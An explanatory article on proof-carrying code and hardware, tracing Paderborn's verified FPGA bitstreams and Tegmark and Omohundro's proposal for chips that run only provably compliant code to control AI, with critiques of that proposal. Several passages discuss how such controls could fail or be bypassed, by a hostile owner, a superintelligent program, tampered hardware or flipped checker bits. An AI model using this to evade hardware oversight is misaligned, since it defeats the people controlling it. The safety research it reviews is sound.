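# Proof-carrying hardware and proposals for provably compliant AI chips

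## What it means for hardware to carry a proof

Proof-carrying hardware is a method for deciding whether it is safe to load a circuit that somebody else designed. The supplier sends the circuit with a formal proof, a chain of logical steps that a computer can check, and the receiver checks the proof before loading the circuit onto the chip. Three computer scientists at Paderborn University in Germany proposed the method in 2009 for chips whose circuitry can change after manufacture. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious idea, "provably compliant hardware", for controlling artificial intelligence. These chips and machines would not act until they had checked that the action obeyed a formal rule. Both proposals derive from a 1990s technique for running untrusted software.

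### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel is the privileged program at its core, with access to all of the machine's memory. Applications can sometimes run much faster by installing a little of their own code in the kernel, but one bad instruction there can corrupt everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, which is software that arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the receiver's rules. This lets a kernel be certain that the code is safe without trusting whoever wrote it.

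In this scheme, the consumer (here the kernel and its designers) publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of the conditions any delivered program must satisfy. The producer writes the program, proves that it satisfies the policy, and sends the program and proof together. The consumer checks the proof once, and after that the program runs at full speed without supervision.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small routines that look at each packet of data arriving from the network and decide whether an application should receive it. Their policy had four rules. The filter may read only from the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forward in its own code, so it must eventually finish. It must not change certain registers (storage slots inside the processor) whose contents the kernel needs afterwards.

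To make these rules checkable, the policy includes a precondition, which is a list of facts that the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the filter. These include that the packet is at least 64 bytes long and that the filter may read any eight-byte word in the packet that starts at a multiple of eight. The policy also includes a mechanical procedure that turns a program into a list of conditions, roughly one for each risky instruction. If the filter loads the word that starts at byte 8, for example, the procedure produces the condition that this word be readable. The proof is that 8 is a multiple of 8 and is less than 64, so the word lies inside the packet and the kernel's guarantee covers it. If the filter instead loaded the word starting at byte 64, there would be no proof, because a packet of exactly 64 bytes has nothing there. The programmer would have to add a test of the packet's length,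 which the proof could then use.

The complete statement that the producer must prove, which Necula and Lee call the safety predicate, has the form

∀r ∀m (Pre ⇒ VC)

Here r ranges over all possible register contents and m over all possible memory states. Pre is the precondition, and VC is the combined condition that the procedure builds by working backwards from the last instruction to the first. The formula means that if the kernel's guarantees hold at the start, no instruction will break the rules.

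The consumer uses its own copy of the procedure to recompute the safety predicate from the code it received, rather than trusting the producer to state it, and then checks that the enclosed proof proves that predicate. Neither step requires cryptography. If someone altered the code in transit, the predicate will almost certainly have changed, and the proof will no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe under the policy, so the tampering did no harm to the kernel.

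Somebody still has to find the proof, which takes much more work than checking it. At each step, a program searching for a proof faces many rules of logic that might apply. Most of them lead nowhere, and for first-order logic (the language of these predicates) no algorithm can settle every case. A checker is given the finished proof and only has to confirm that each step uses a rule correctly. Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no human help. Their checker took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds on a 175-megahertz processor.

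The gap between producing a proof and checking one matters for trust as well as speed. Their checker was about five pages of C code, short enough for a sceptical programmer to read or rewrite from scratch. The prover can be large, buggy or even malicious, because a correct checker will reject any invalid proof.

The four filters were very easy programs, though, with between 8 and 47 instructions each and no loops. A loop requires an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and the system could not find invariants automatically. For a routine of 39 instructions with a single small loop, Necula and Lee wrote the invariant by hand. They also warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, though they had not run into this in practice. The filters with proofs ran about ten times faster than under the standard alternative, which interprets each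 filter and checks it as it runs. For one filter, this speedup had made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured.

The guarantee also extends exactly as far as the policy does. A filter that threw away every packet would satisfy all four rules.

With proof-carrying code, the consumer has to trust slightly more than its own checker, although people often summarise it as trusting the checker alone. *Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware* (Wiersema, 2021), a Paderborn thesis, uses the more careful notion of a trusted base, meaning all the files and tools that must work correctly for the verification to mean anything. For the packet filters, this includes the checker, the policy, the procedure that generates the predicate, and the processor, which has to behave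 as its formal description says. Necula and Lee's description left out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts because their memory rules did not depend on them, but a policy about timing would have required including them.

### Circuits that arrive as files

Most chips leave the factory with their circuits fixed, but the owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can set its circuit later. An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks joined by wires and programmable switches. Each block contains lookup tables, which give an output for every combination of inputs, and flip-flops, which store single bits. The owner sets the circuit by loading a file called a bitstream, which determines the contents of the tables and the positions of the switches. Loading another bitstream changes the circuit, and some FPGAs can replace one region of it while the rest keeps running.

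Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language, and a chain of software tools translates the description into logic gates, fits the gates to the blocks on the chip, places them, routes the wires between them and writes out the bitstream. The bitstream can then travel over the internet like any software update. Wiersema mentions FPGAs used in avionics, supercomputers and network defence, and on Mars.

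This is convenient, but it gives an attacker many opportunities to tamper with the circuit. Designers under time pressure buy ready-made modules from other companies, and they have little choice but to use the chip vendor's own tools. Either could add something to the circuit that the designer didn't ask for. Such an addition is usually called a hardware Trojan, and it might be a kill switch that disables the chip or a backdoor that lets an outsider in. Someone could also change the bitstream in storage or on its way to the customer.

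In her doctoral thesis at Paderborn, *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, Drzevitzky also points out that the effects of a newly loaded circuit are harder to predict than those of a new program. A program runs on a processor whose instructions are known in advance, so one can say what each line will do. A new circuit becomes part of the machine and can affect the parts around it. Thorough verification would help, but the receiving device is often a small embedded system that lacks the computing power for it, or the time if it must load the circuit immediately.

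The common defences protect a bitstream during delivery but do not show what the circuit does. Encryption keeps the contents secret, and a digital signature shows who sent the bitstream and that nobody has changed it since. An honest supplier who has unknowingly built in an infected module will sign the infected bitstream, and the signature will be valid. Necula and Lee had made the same complaint about software, that one can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Signatures can also fail to prove origin or integrity. Wiersema describes an attack in which the researchers Ender, Moradi and Paar got around the encryption and authentication of bitstreams, so that the customer received a file that passed every test of origin but was under the attacker's control.

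Encryption is still useful alongside a proof, because the proof does not keep the design secret. Drzevitzky treats the two as compatible, with the consumer decrypting the file before checking the proof.

### The Paderborn proposal

Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner (2009), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, a conference paper that came before the thesis, applied Necula and Lee's division of labour to bitstreams. As the thesis sets it out, the exchange runs like this:

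1. The consumer writes a specification of the circuit it wants and a safety policy, and sends both to the producer.
2. The producer designs the circuit and runs the tools that turn it into a bitstream.
3. The producer computes a proof that the circuit satisfies the policy, and packs bitstream and proof into one file.
4. The consumer separates the two again, recovers the circuit from the bitstream, and works out for itself what statement the proof ought to prove.
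5. The consumer checks that the proof is valid and that it proves this statement. If both checks succeed, it loads the circuit.

Without step 4 the scheme would be worthless, because a cheating producer could send a valid proof about a different circuit or a weaker policy. The consumer derives the statement from its own policy and the bitstream it received, so a proof of anything else will not match.

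The first policy the group tried was equivalence, which requires the delivered circuit to give the same output as the specification for every possible input. The group used a comparison circuit called a miter to turn this into a problem that existing logic software could solve. Equivalence is much stricter than the packet-filter rules, which let the filter's author do anything within certain bounds. It rules out any Trojan that changes what the circuit computes. Drzevitzky and Platzner (2011) singled out hardware Trojans as a concern when they developed the approach further in *Achieving Hardware Security for Reconfigurable Systems on Chip*. But the consumer needs a complete description of the circuit's behaviour before ordering it, which is much more than a few things the circuit must never do.

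Drzevitzky set three aims for the method, including usability and flexibility. Usability means that the consumer's share of the work is light enough to do just before loading the circuit, because the producer has already done the heavy computation. Flexibility means that the consumer chooses the policy, which need not concern what the circuit computes. In one of her examples, a consumer might require two modules on the same chip to be physically separated by a strip of unused logic blocks. The producer would mark the strip, and the consumer would only have to confirm that it is wide enough.

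Robustness means that any accident or attack before delivery must cause a check to fail, even when the consumer has no prior reason to trust the producer or the channel. This is the most ambitious of the aims, and Drzevitzky states that it depends on the policy capturing every security need of the consumer's platform. A threat that the consumer left out of the policy will pass the check. The method does not cover physical attacks, including those that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use.

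Drzevitzky also writes that the receiving system needs only a trusted proof checker. As with the packet filters, Wiersema's list of what must be trusted is longer, and includes the consumer's specification and policy, its other verification tools and the physical FPGA. One of those tools must be able to read a bitstream back as a circuit. This was an obstacle for commercial chips because manufacturers keep their bitstream formats secret, so the early Paderborn experiments used an abstract FPGA that existed only as a model.

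### Two proposals with the same initials

The two proposals have different structures, though both are abbreviated PCH and a reader could mistake the later one for an extension of the earlier. In proof-carrying hardware, the proof is about the circuit in a file that someone wants to load onto an FPGA. The FPGA itself is an ordinary chip.

Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware as physical hardware whose operation is governed by a "provable contract", meaning that secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the action can take place. Their leading example is a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI systems, built to run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification. In this example, the hardware checks a proof about software. Tegmark and Omohundro propose similar controls for drones and DNA synthesis machines.

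Moving the checker into the device changes who might want to cheat. A consumer in the Paderborn scheme writes the policy for its own protection and has no reason to skip the check, but the owner of a provably compliant GPU may want to skip it if the rule forbids something the owner would like to run. The owner can also open the case. The device itself must therefore be proved sound: its checking logic must be correct, no program can be able to run without being checked, and the device must withstand tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the security of their system depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. They list a rigorous theory of provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

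The Paderborn method could in principle help here. If the checking logic were a circuit on an FPGA, its supplier could deliver it with a proof that it matches its specification. That would deal with design errors and some Trojans, but not with an owner who attacks the finished chip with a probe, since Drzevitzky excluded physical attacks.

The word "provable" is also used somewhat loosely. Under the 2023 definition, a contract may check a proof about a program or a cryptographic signature. A device that checks only signatures establishes that some authority approved the program, but not that the program deserved approval. The same is true of a signed bitstream.

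Tegmark and Omohundro credit proof-carrying code to Necula and cite his work from the late 1990s, but they do not cite the Paderborn papers. Both proposals build on proof-carrying code, but the later one does not build on the earlier. The Paderborn measurements are therefore evidence about how much work it takes to prove and check properties of circuits. The Paderborn work did not test a chip that enforces rules on its owner's software.

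## How the proof is made and checked, and where it stops

A half adder is a small circuit that adds two bits, X and Y, and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum bit should be X XOR Y, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose a consumer orders a circuit for the sum bit alone. One producer builds it from simpler gates and sends (X AND NOT Y) OR (NOT X AND Y). Another mistakenly sends X OR Y.

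One can compare a delivered circuit with the specification by building a miter, a test circuit that feeds the same inputs to both and outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ.

| X | Y | Specification | Correct circuit | Its miter | Faulty circuit | Its miter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

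The miter for the correct circuit never outputs 1, so that circuit is equivalent to the specification even though its gates are different. The miter for the faulty circuit outputs 1 when X and Y are both 1, so no valid proof of equivalence exists for that circuit.

Four rows are enough here because two bits have only four combinations. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to list, so the producer needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

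### A proof by contradiction

The producer first turns the miter into a logical formula made of clauses. Each clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. Every gate adds a few clauses, and one more clause requires the miter's final output to be 1. Any input that makes the two circuits differ would satisfy every clause, so to prove the circuits equivalent, the producer must prove that no input satisfies them all.

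Drzevitzky illustrates such a proof with a formula of four clauses. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", it runs:

1. a ∨ b ∨ c
2. a ∨ ¬c
3. ¬a
4. ¬b ∨ c
5. ¬c, from lines 2 and 3
6. ¬b, from lines 4 and 5
7. contradiction, from lines 1, 3, 5 and 6

Line 3 makes *a* false, so line 2 can hold only if *c* is false too. Then line 4 can hold only if *b* is false. But line 1 holds only if at least one of the three is true, so the four lines can't all hold. Logicians call this a resolution proof. Each step cancels a variable in one clause against its negation in another and combines what is left into a new clause.

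The checker only has to confirm that each new line follows from the lines it cites, so its work grows in proportion to the number of steps. The producer finds those steps by running a SAT solver, a program that searches for either a way to satisfy a formula or a proof that there is none. No known method does this quickly for every formula.

### Why the consumer rebuilds the miter

To tie the proof to the delivered circuit, the producer in Drzevitzky's prototype first writes the finished bitstream, then reads the circuit back out of it and builds the miter from that circuit. The consumer reads the same bitstream, builds its own miter using its own copy of the specification, and compares it with the miter in the delivered proof before checking the proof's steps.

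Suppose an attacker intercepts the correct half adder and substitutes the X OR Y circuit, but doesn't change the proof. The consumer's miter now contains an OR gate that the proof's miter lacks, so the comparison fails. If the attacker also replaces the miter in the proof, the comparison succeeds, but the steps no longer lead to a contradiction because the new formula has a solution. The same applies to a dishonest producer, and to an honest one whose design tools have changed the circuit without the producer's knowledge. An altered circuit passes only if it still matches the specification for every input.

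Drzevitzky also deliberately tampered with the prototype's files, and the checks caught every change. She chose the changes herself, so the test is weaker evidence than the argument above. She also had no tool to verify the first step, the translation from the hardware description language into logic. Her specification was the translated version, so any error in the translation would have become part of it.

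### When checking is nearly as hard as proving

Drzevitzky measured the costs on a 2.4-gigahertz machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. Adders were easy. For a 64-bit adder and subtractor, proving took 0.24 seconds and checking 0.13. Multipliers were a different matter:

| Multiplier | Proving time | Checking time | Memory for proving | Memory for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 0.54 s | 0.48 s | 1.4 MiB | 2.2 MiB |
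| 8-bit | 15.3 s | 11.2 s | 25.7 MiB | 44.0 MiB |
| 10-bit | 256 s | 191 s | 375 MiB | 653 MiB |
| 16-bit | out of memory after 3,732 s | no proof to check | at least 2.5 GiB | no proof to check |

Adding two bits to each number made both tasks more than ten times slower. Checking one step of a resolution proof takes little computation, but checking an enormous number of steps still takes a lot, and here the checker even needed more memory than the solver. A small embedded device would gain little from receiving such a proof.

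Other formulas gave much better results. On a set of standard problems from a 2008 solver competition, the producer's share of the combined proving and checking time ranged from 74 to 99.7 per cent. Shares like these flatter the method a little, because a share of 50 per cent means that the consumer works as hard as the producer. Wiersema uses a stricter measure:

shift of workload = (producer's time − consumer's time) / producer's time

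Equal effort now scores zero. Counting only proving and checking, the 10-bit multiplier scores about 26 per cent.

### Circuits with memory

The half adder has no memory, so its output depends only on its present inputs. Most useful circuits also store bits in flip-flops and update them at each tick of a clock, so their output also depends on earlier inputs. Drzevitzky's main experiment used 32 circuits that control access to memory shared by several modules on a chip. Some enforced fixed rules, while others changed the rules during operation. Under one policy, for example, a module that reads one of two conflicting memory ranges loses access to the other.

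She compared clocked circuits by unrolling them over 1,000 clock cycles. Her tools made one copy of the logic for each cycle and wired the stored bits from each copy into the next, which produced one large circuit without memory. Even a monitor for one module and two memory ranges became a formula with 94,002 variables and 245,001 clauses.

Over all 32 monitors, the producer accounted for 98.86 per cent of the proving and checking time, which is the method's best result. But its share of the total running time, which includes the rest of the work on both sides, was 76.98 per cent, and its share of the memory was only 51.66 per cent. Nearly all of the consumer's effort went into rebuilding the miter, the step that protects the consumer from tampering. For the largest monitor, the consumer's tools used slightly more memory than the producer's, about 2 gigabytes when added together.

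The figure for total running time also includes the producer's work in laying out the circuit, which the producer would have to do for any customer. A more useful measure is how much time the consumer saves by not finding the proof itself. Drzevitzky's timings add up to about 73 seconds of consumer time for all 32 monitors, with less than one second of that spent checking proofs. Building the same miters and then running the solver would have taken the consumer about 155 seconds on the same machine. The delivered proofs therefore roughly halved the consumer's work, a much smaller saving than 98.86 per cent suggests.

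The 1,000-cycle bound is a more serious weakness. A chip running at 100 megahertz completes 1,000 cycles in ten microseconds, and the proof does not rule out misbehavior on cycle 1,001. For some designs, an engineer can show that checking a certain number of cycles covers every case. Without such an argument, the consumer has a guarantee only for the first 1,000 cycles.

### Removing the bound

Isenberg and Wehrheim's *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) replaced the long unrolled history with an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every clock cycle preserves. If the invariant also implies the safety property, the property always holds.

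For example, a consumer might want a guarantee that a three-bit counter never reaches 5, where the counter starts at 0, adds 2 on every cycle, and returns to 0 after 6. The invariant "the count is even" proves this without anyone stepping through the cycles, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even count gives another even count, and 5 is odd. "The count is not 5" would not work as the invariant, because it allows a count of 3, which would become 5 on the next cycle.

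In general, let I describe the starting states, T the changes that one clock cycle can make, P the safety property, and F the proposed invariant, with F′ meaning F applied to the next state. The consumer checks that three combinations are impossible:

1. **I ∧ ¬F.** No starting state violates F.
2. **F ∧ T ∧ ¬F′.** No single cycle leads from a state that satisfies F to one that violates it.
3. **F ∧ ¬P.** No state that satisfies F violates the safety property.

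The producer finds F automatically with an algorithm called IC3 and ships it with the bitstream. As before, the consumer builds its own test circuit from the delivered bitstream and its own property. If someone alters F in transit and it still passes all three tests, the altered F is also a good reason to believe the circuit is safe.

For multipliers that work over many clock cycles, proving time rose from 0.28 seconds at 8 bits to 73,910 seconds, more than 20 hours, at 128 bits. Checking the 128-bit circuit took 0.17 seconds. Each proof was under 1.5 kilobytes, while proofs from the unrolling method had reached 700 megabytes. But the multipliers that Drzevitzky's solver could not handle worked in a single pass with no memory, and Isenberg and Wehrheim recommend their method only for clocked circuits.

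The gap was also narrower on some harder benchmarks. One took 2.92 seconds to prove and 1.11 to check, and another took 513 seconds to prove and 22.5 to check. Checking takes longer because the consumer has to run a SAT solver on the three conditions instead of just following finished steps. The second condition is hard to check when a single clock cycle can do complicated things. Isenberg and Wehrheim suggest that the producer could then add a resolution-style proof of that condition.

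### More properties, on real chips

Isenberg and Wehrheim's method can in principle handle any safety property, but someone must first express the property as a circuit that signals violations. Wiersema's thesis extended the range of properties handled in practice to include upper limits on how long a module takes to finish its work and information-flow guarantees, such as that secret data never leaks. To check for leaks, a miter can compare two copies of the same circuit that receive the same public inputs but different secrets. If their public outputs can never differ, the outputs reveal nothing about the secret.

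To handle larger circuits, Wiersema lets the producer simplify the miter before proving anything. The specification and the delivered circuit often share a lot of logic, and merging the duplicated parts can make the remaining problem much smaller. Sometimes nothing remains to prove, so the producer has no proof to send. But the consumer must repeat the same simplifications, so the two sides have to agree in advance on which ones to allow.

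The consumer can also avoid the need for a large proof by putting a small monitor between a large module and whatever the module might damage. Only the monitor then needs a proof, as with Drzevitzky's memory circuits. The monitor blocks forbidden actions while the chip runs, but it takes up space on the chip and can't make a bad module useful. Wiersema points out that a circuit full of bugs may end up being shut off.

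The other obstacle was that manufacturers keep bitstream formats secret, so Drzevitzky had to use an imaginary FPGA. Researchers have worked out the formats of several commercial chips, but Wiersema chose not to rely on these reconstructions because they might be incomplete and the manufacturer could change the format at any time.

Wiersema instead loaded a virtual FPGA onto a real one. The virtual FPGA is a circuit with its own lookup tables and wiring, and its bitstream format is public. The producer's proof is about the circuit loaded into the virtual FPGA. Wiersema used this setup to run verified circuits on commercial hardware and gave live demonstrations, including one with image filters.

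A small virtual FPGA with 72 lookup tables took up 4,787 of the chip's physical ones, about 66 times as many. The manufacturer's software estimated that the system's maximum clock speed would fall from 102 megahertz to below 1 megahertz, but Wiersema considers this far too pessimistic because the software handles loops in the virtual layer badly. The consumer must also trust the manufacturer's tools to build that layer correctly. Wiersema argues that this risk is modest, since someone who corrupts the layer in advance cannot know where a future circuit will put its sensitive signals.

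### Proofs about the design

Eric Love, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris avoided closed bitstream formats by proving properties of the design as written in a subset of Verilog, a hardware description language. Their variant uses Coq, a proof assistant that helps a person build the proof and checks every step. Proof-carrying code also began with theorem proving, which can express a wide range of properties. But their method takes skilled work and requires suppliers to hand over their source code, which many regard as a trade secret.

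The consumer must then turn the verified design into a bitstream, and the tools that do this could add something after the proof has been checked. Wiersema cites an attack by Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch that does this, and reports that the Paderborn method can detect it. Jin proposed testing the tools by comparing the flow of secret data in a design before and after conversion. A clean result for one design would not show that the tools are trustworthy, because a careful attacker has reason to make them tamper with only some circuits. The Paderborn method is also incomplete. In 2021 Wiersema and two colleagues reported malicious circuits that checking at the bitstream level misses.

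### Limits that better solvers will not remove

Faster solvers would help with multipliers but would not fix an incomplete policy. Even equivalence, a demanding requirement, covers only a circuit's outputs. Two circuits with identical outputs can still differ in speed or power use, and if the specification contains a mistake, an equivalent circuit will contain it too.

Faster solvers would not shrink the trusted base either. In Drzevitzky's prototype, it includes the software that reads the bitstream, builds the miter and compares the two miters. A bug in any of that software could let a bad circuit through with a valid proof. Wiersema's newer tools include a formally verified proof checker, which uses more memory, but the checker was already the easiest part of the trusted base to get right.

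For some properties, proof-carrying hardware saves the consumer no work. Drzevitzky's example is a scanner that looks for configurations that would cause a short circuit inside the chip. The producer can run the scan and find nothing, but no known certificate of that result is quicker to check than scanning again, so the consumer would have to run the full scan too.

The proof applies to the circuit design in a file, so it cannot prevent copying of the design or physical attacks on the chip that runs it.

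## The case for provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee that holds against a hostile owner, and even against a superintelligent program trying to get around the rules. Their plan therefore covers machines and institutions as well as chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro's broadest term is a provably compliant system, which is any hardware, software, social arrangement or combination of these that provably meets a formal specification. Provably compliant hardware is the physical case, in which a provable contract checks each action before the device takes it. They describe such a contract as a generalisation of the smart contract, a program that a blockchain carries out exactly as written. A smart contract might release a payment once certain conditions hold, and a provable contract would allow a physical act, such as starting a DNA synthesiser, in the same way.

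The rules will sometimes need to change, so the proposal also includes provable meta-contracts, which limit how anyone can create or modify other contracts. A meta-contract might specify the vote required to change the synthesiser's rule. The highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values that every other contract must satisfy.

The proposed path has three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
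2. AI writes them out as proof-carrying code.
3. A global industry standard makes powerful hardware and operating systems run nothing but proof-carrying code, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would come first, followed by the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their plan, the GPU would not run an uncertified design program. If the terrorists got past that, the synthesiser would still require a proof that the DNA was safe, and so would the drones before taking off.

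They compare this with drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it. They want AI developers to carry the same burden, with hardware enforcing the standards automatically. The comparison supports putting the burden on the developer, but not the demand for mathematical proof. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which estimate how often a drug does harm, and they approve many drugs with known side effects. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, drew the same comparison and asked only for "quantitative safety bounds", like the percentage of patients who suffer side effects. That is much looser than the standard he asked for earlier in the talk, which was to make harm physically impossible.

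### The argument

The case that this is the only path to controllable AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to reason about them formally.
2. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently capable adversary will find that way.
4. Nobody can fake a proof, however intelligent they are, and checking one is cheap.
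5. So only infrastructure with proofs of safety can guarantee safety.

The second premise is the most technical, and it also shows how much depends on the first.

### What a missing proof shows

Tegmark and Omohundro base the second premise on Gödel's completeness theorem. Suppose Γ is a list of axioms and φ is a statement, both in first-order logic. The theorem is that if φ is true in every structure that satisfies Γ, then there is a proof of φ from Γ. Equivalently, if there is no proof of φ from Γ, then φ is false in at least one structure that satisfies Γ.

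That structure need not be the actual device. The three-bit counter from earlier goes up in twos from 0, so it never reaches 5. If the engineer's axioms leave out the starting value, they can't be used to prove this, because a counter that starts at 1 also satisfies them, and it goes to 3 and then 5. The lack of a proof is due to a gap in the axioms rather than a fault in the counter.

The inference works if the axioms describe the system completely and the system has finitely many states, as every real computer does. One could then list every state the system can reach from its starting state. If the list includes a bad state, the route to it is an attack, and otherwise the list is a proof of safety.

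For most devices, nobody could write that list. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A proof can often use a shortcut, such as the fact that the counter is always even, but most complexity theorists believe that no practical proof system offers a short proof for every safe design. Failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. For example, Drzevitzky's solver ran out of memory on a 16-bit multiplier, which did not show whether the multiplier was correct.

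In online discussions of the proposal in 2024, Omohundro replied to critics that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify. I think this is a good reply, but it replaces the original premise with a policy.

It amounts to refusing to run anything that lacks a proof. This policy doesn't rely on Gödel's theorem. It rejects some safe programs, and how many depends on how good the provers are.

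### The model and the machine

Even a complete proof covers only a description of the chip, and the physical chip can differ from that description. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, made this the first of five objections. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs in the code, but it did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor in the lander's computer would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk in place.

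Omohundro himself gives one of the best examples of the gap. In the digital description of a memory chip, reading one row of cells has no effect on the next row. In many real chips, repeatedly reading a row can flip nearby bits, and attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to extract cryptographic keys. A proof based on the digital description would be valid, but the attack would still work. Omohundro proposes that engineers formally describe the chip's underlying electrical behaviour, work out every dangerous access pattern, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns.

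That would deal with Rowhammer, but the electrical description is also an approximation. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge problems is to put limits on the error. If a proof shows that the modelled temperature of a chip never exceeds 40 degrees, and engineers know that the model is wrong by at most 5 degrees, then the real chip stays at or below 45. The 40-degree limit can be proved from the model, but the 5-degree margin has to come from physics and measurement, and an attacker may push the chip into conditions that nobody measured. Omohundro accepts that every formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers.

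Several of the same researchers developed the idea with a larger group in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They divide the task between a world model that describes the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Hatfield-Dodds objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model is accurate.

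Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps more.

The disagreement is clearest over DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answers that a guarantee requires much less. One could compare each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let the virus into a cell. This would also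 block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

Ammann's version is a far smaller problem than simulating a body, so Dickson overestimates the difficulty for this one property. But Dickson also mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools. Ammann's test would miss this DNA because it wouldn't need to enter the cell by itself, so the overapproximation is sound only for the kind of harm it models.

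Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the wires and transistors in a particular machine match the ones in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which a hidden capacitor, charged by a rare instruction, eventually opens a backdoor in a chip. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a device, but adds that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. A chip with an extra capacitor could hold the same cryptographic key as one without it.

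### Adversaries and checkers

The premise that a capable adversary will find any flaw is plausible for ordinary software and chips. Omohundro points to Sinkclose, a flaw disclosed in 2024 that affected AMD processors going back to 2006. Human experts took up to 18 years to expose it, and a tireless AI might be much faster.

But some violations are possible and just too hard to find. A digital signature is a string of bits, so among all the possible strings there is one that would pass as an authority's signature on a malicious program. Cryptographers believe that finding it would take more computation than anyone could perform, but nobody has proved this. Tegmark and Omohundro allow provable contracts to check signatures, so part of their infrastructure would rest on an unproved assumption. The assumption may be very good, but in that case a system can be safe enough to rely on without an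 unconditional proof.

Their claim about checking is stronger. A checker for Metamath, a simple formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. An operating system could also record which programs it has checked, so each needs checking only once. But checking takes little computation only when the proof is reasonably short, as the Paderborn multipliers showed. No intelligence can make a false theorem true, but an attacker might make a checker accept a bad proof by flipping a bit in its memory.

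The conclusion is right that testing alone can't rule out every failure, and that a proof can rule out a specified failure in a specified model. That is a good reason to want proofs in critical systems, but it doesn't show that proofs are the only path to adequate safety. Ammann, who supports the wider programme, presents it as one part of a portfolio.

### Specifying "don't harm humans"

A chip can enforce a rule only if someone has written it formally. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work can start before anyone knows how to formalise "Don't harm humans", because easier rules, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer, are already valuable. Omohundro also lists coarse rules for all software, such as no access to memory outside a program's own area and no exposure of private information. He argues that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes.

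Omohundro then extends the list to machines, with the rule that robots, cars and planes shouldn't crash into things or harm humans. This is a big step, because a programming language defines exactly which memory belongs to a program, but there is no comparable definition of harm. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and inspecting the photograph alone wouldn't reveal this.

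Ammann largely accepts the point for open-ended uses and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. The approach suits systems that scientists already understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where engineers can specify dangerous states and prove that a controller avoids them.

Securing grids and computers would make many attacks harder, including attacks by AI. But Tegmark and Omohundro also offer their method to anyone who wants to be sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". The easy rules don't guarantee this, because a program could respect every memory limit and keep every password private while designing a pathogen.

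If AI wrote the difficult specification, the problem of trust would return, because someone would have to judge whether the formal version matches what people intended. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to remain responsible for this step, with AI helping to find what they have left out.

### Programs in place of neural networks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model far too large for formal verification. Tegmark and Omohundro mostly agree. They expect verified programs will generally not be neural networks, because language models look too messy inside.

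Instead, they want to use networks to produce ordinary software. A language model could write the program directly, or researchers could use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to extract an algorithm from a trained network. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small success with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

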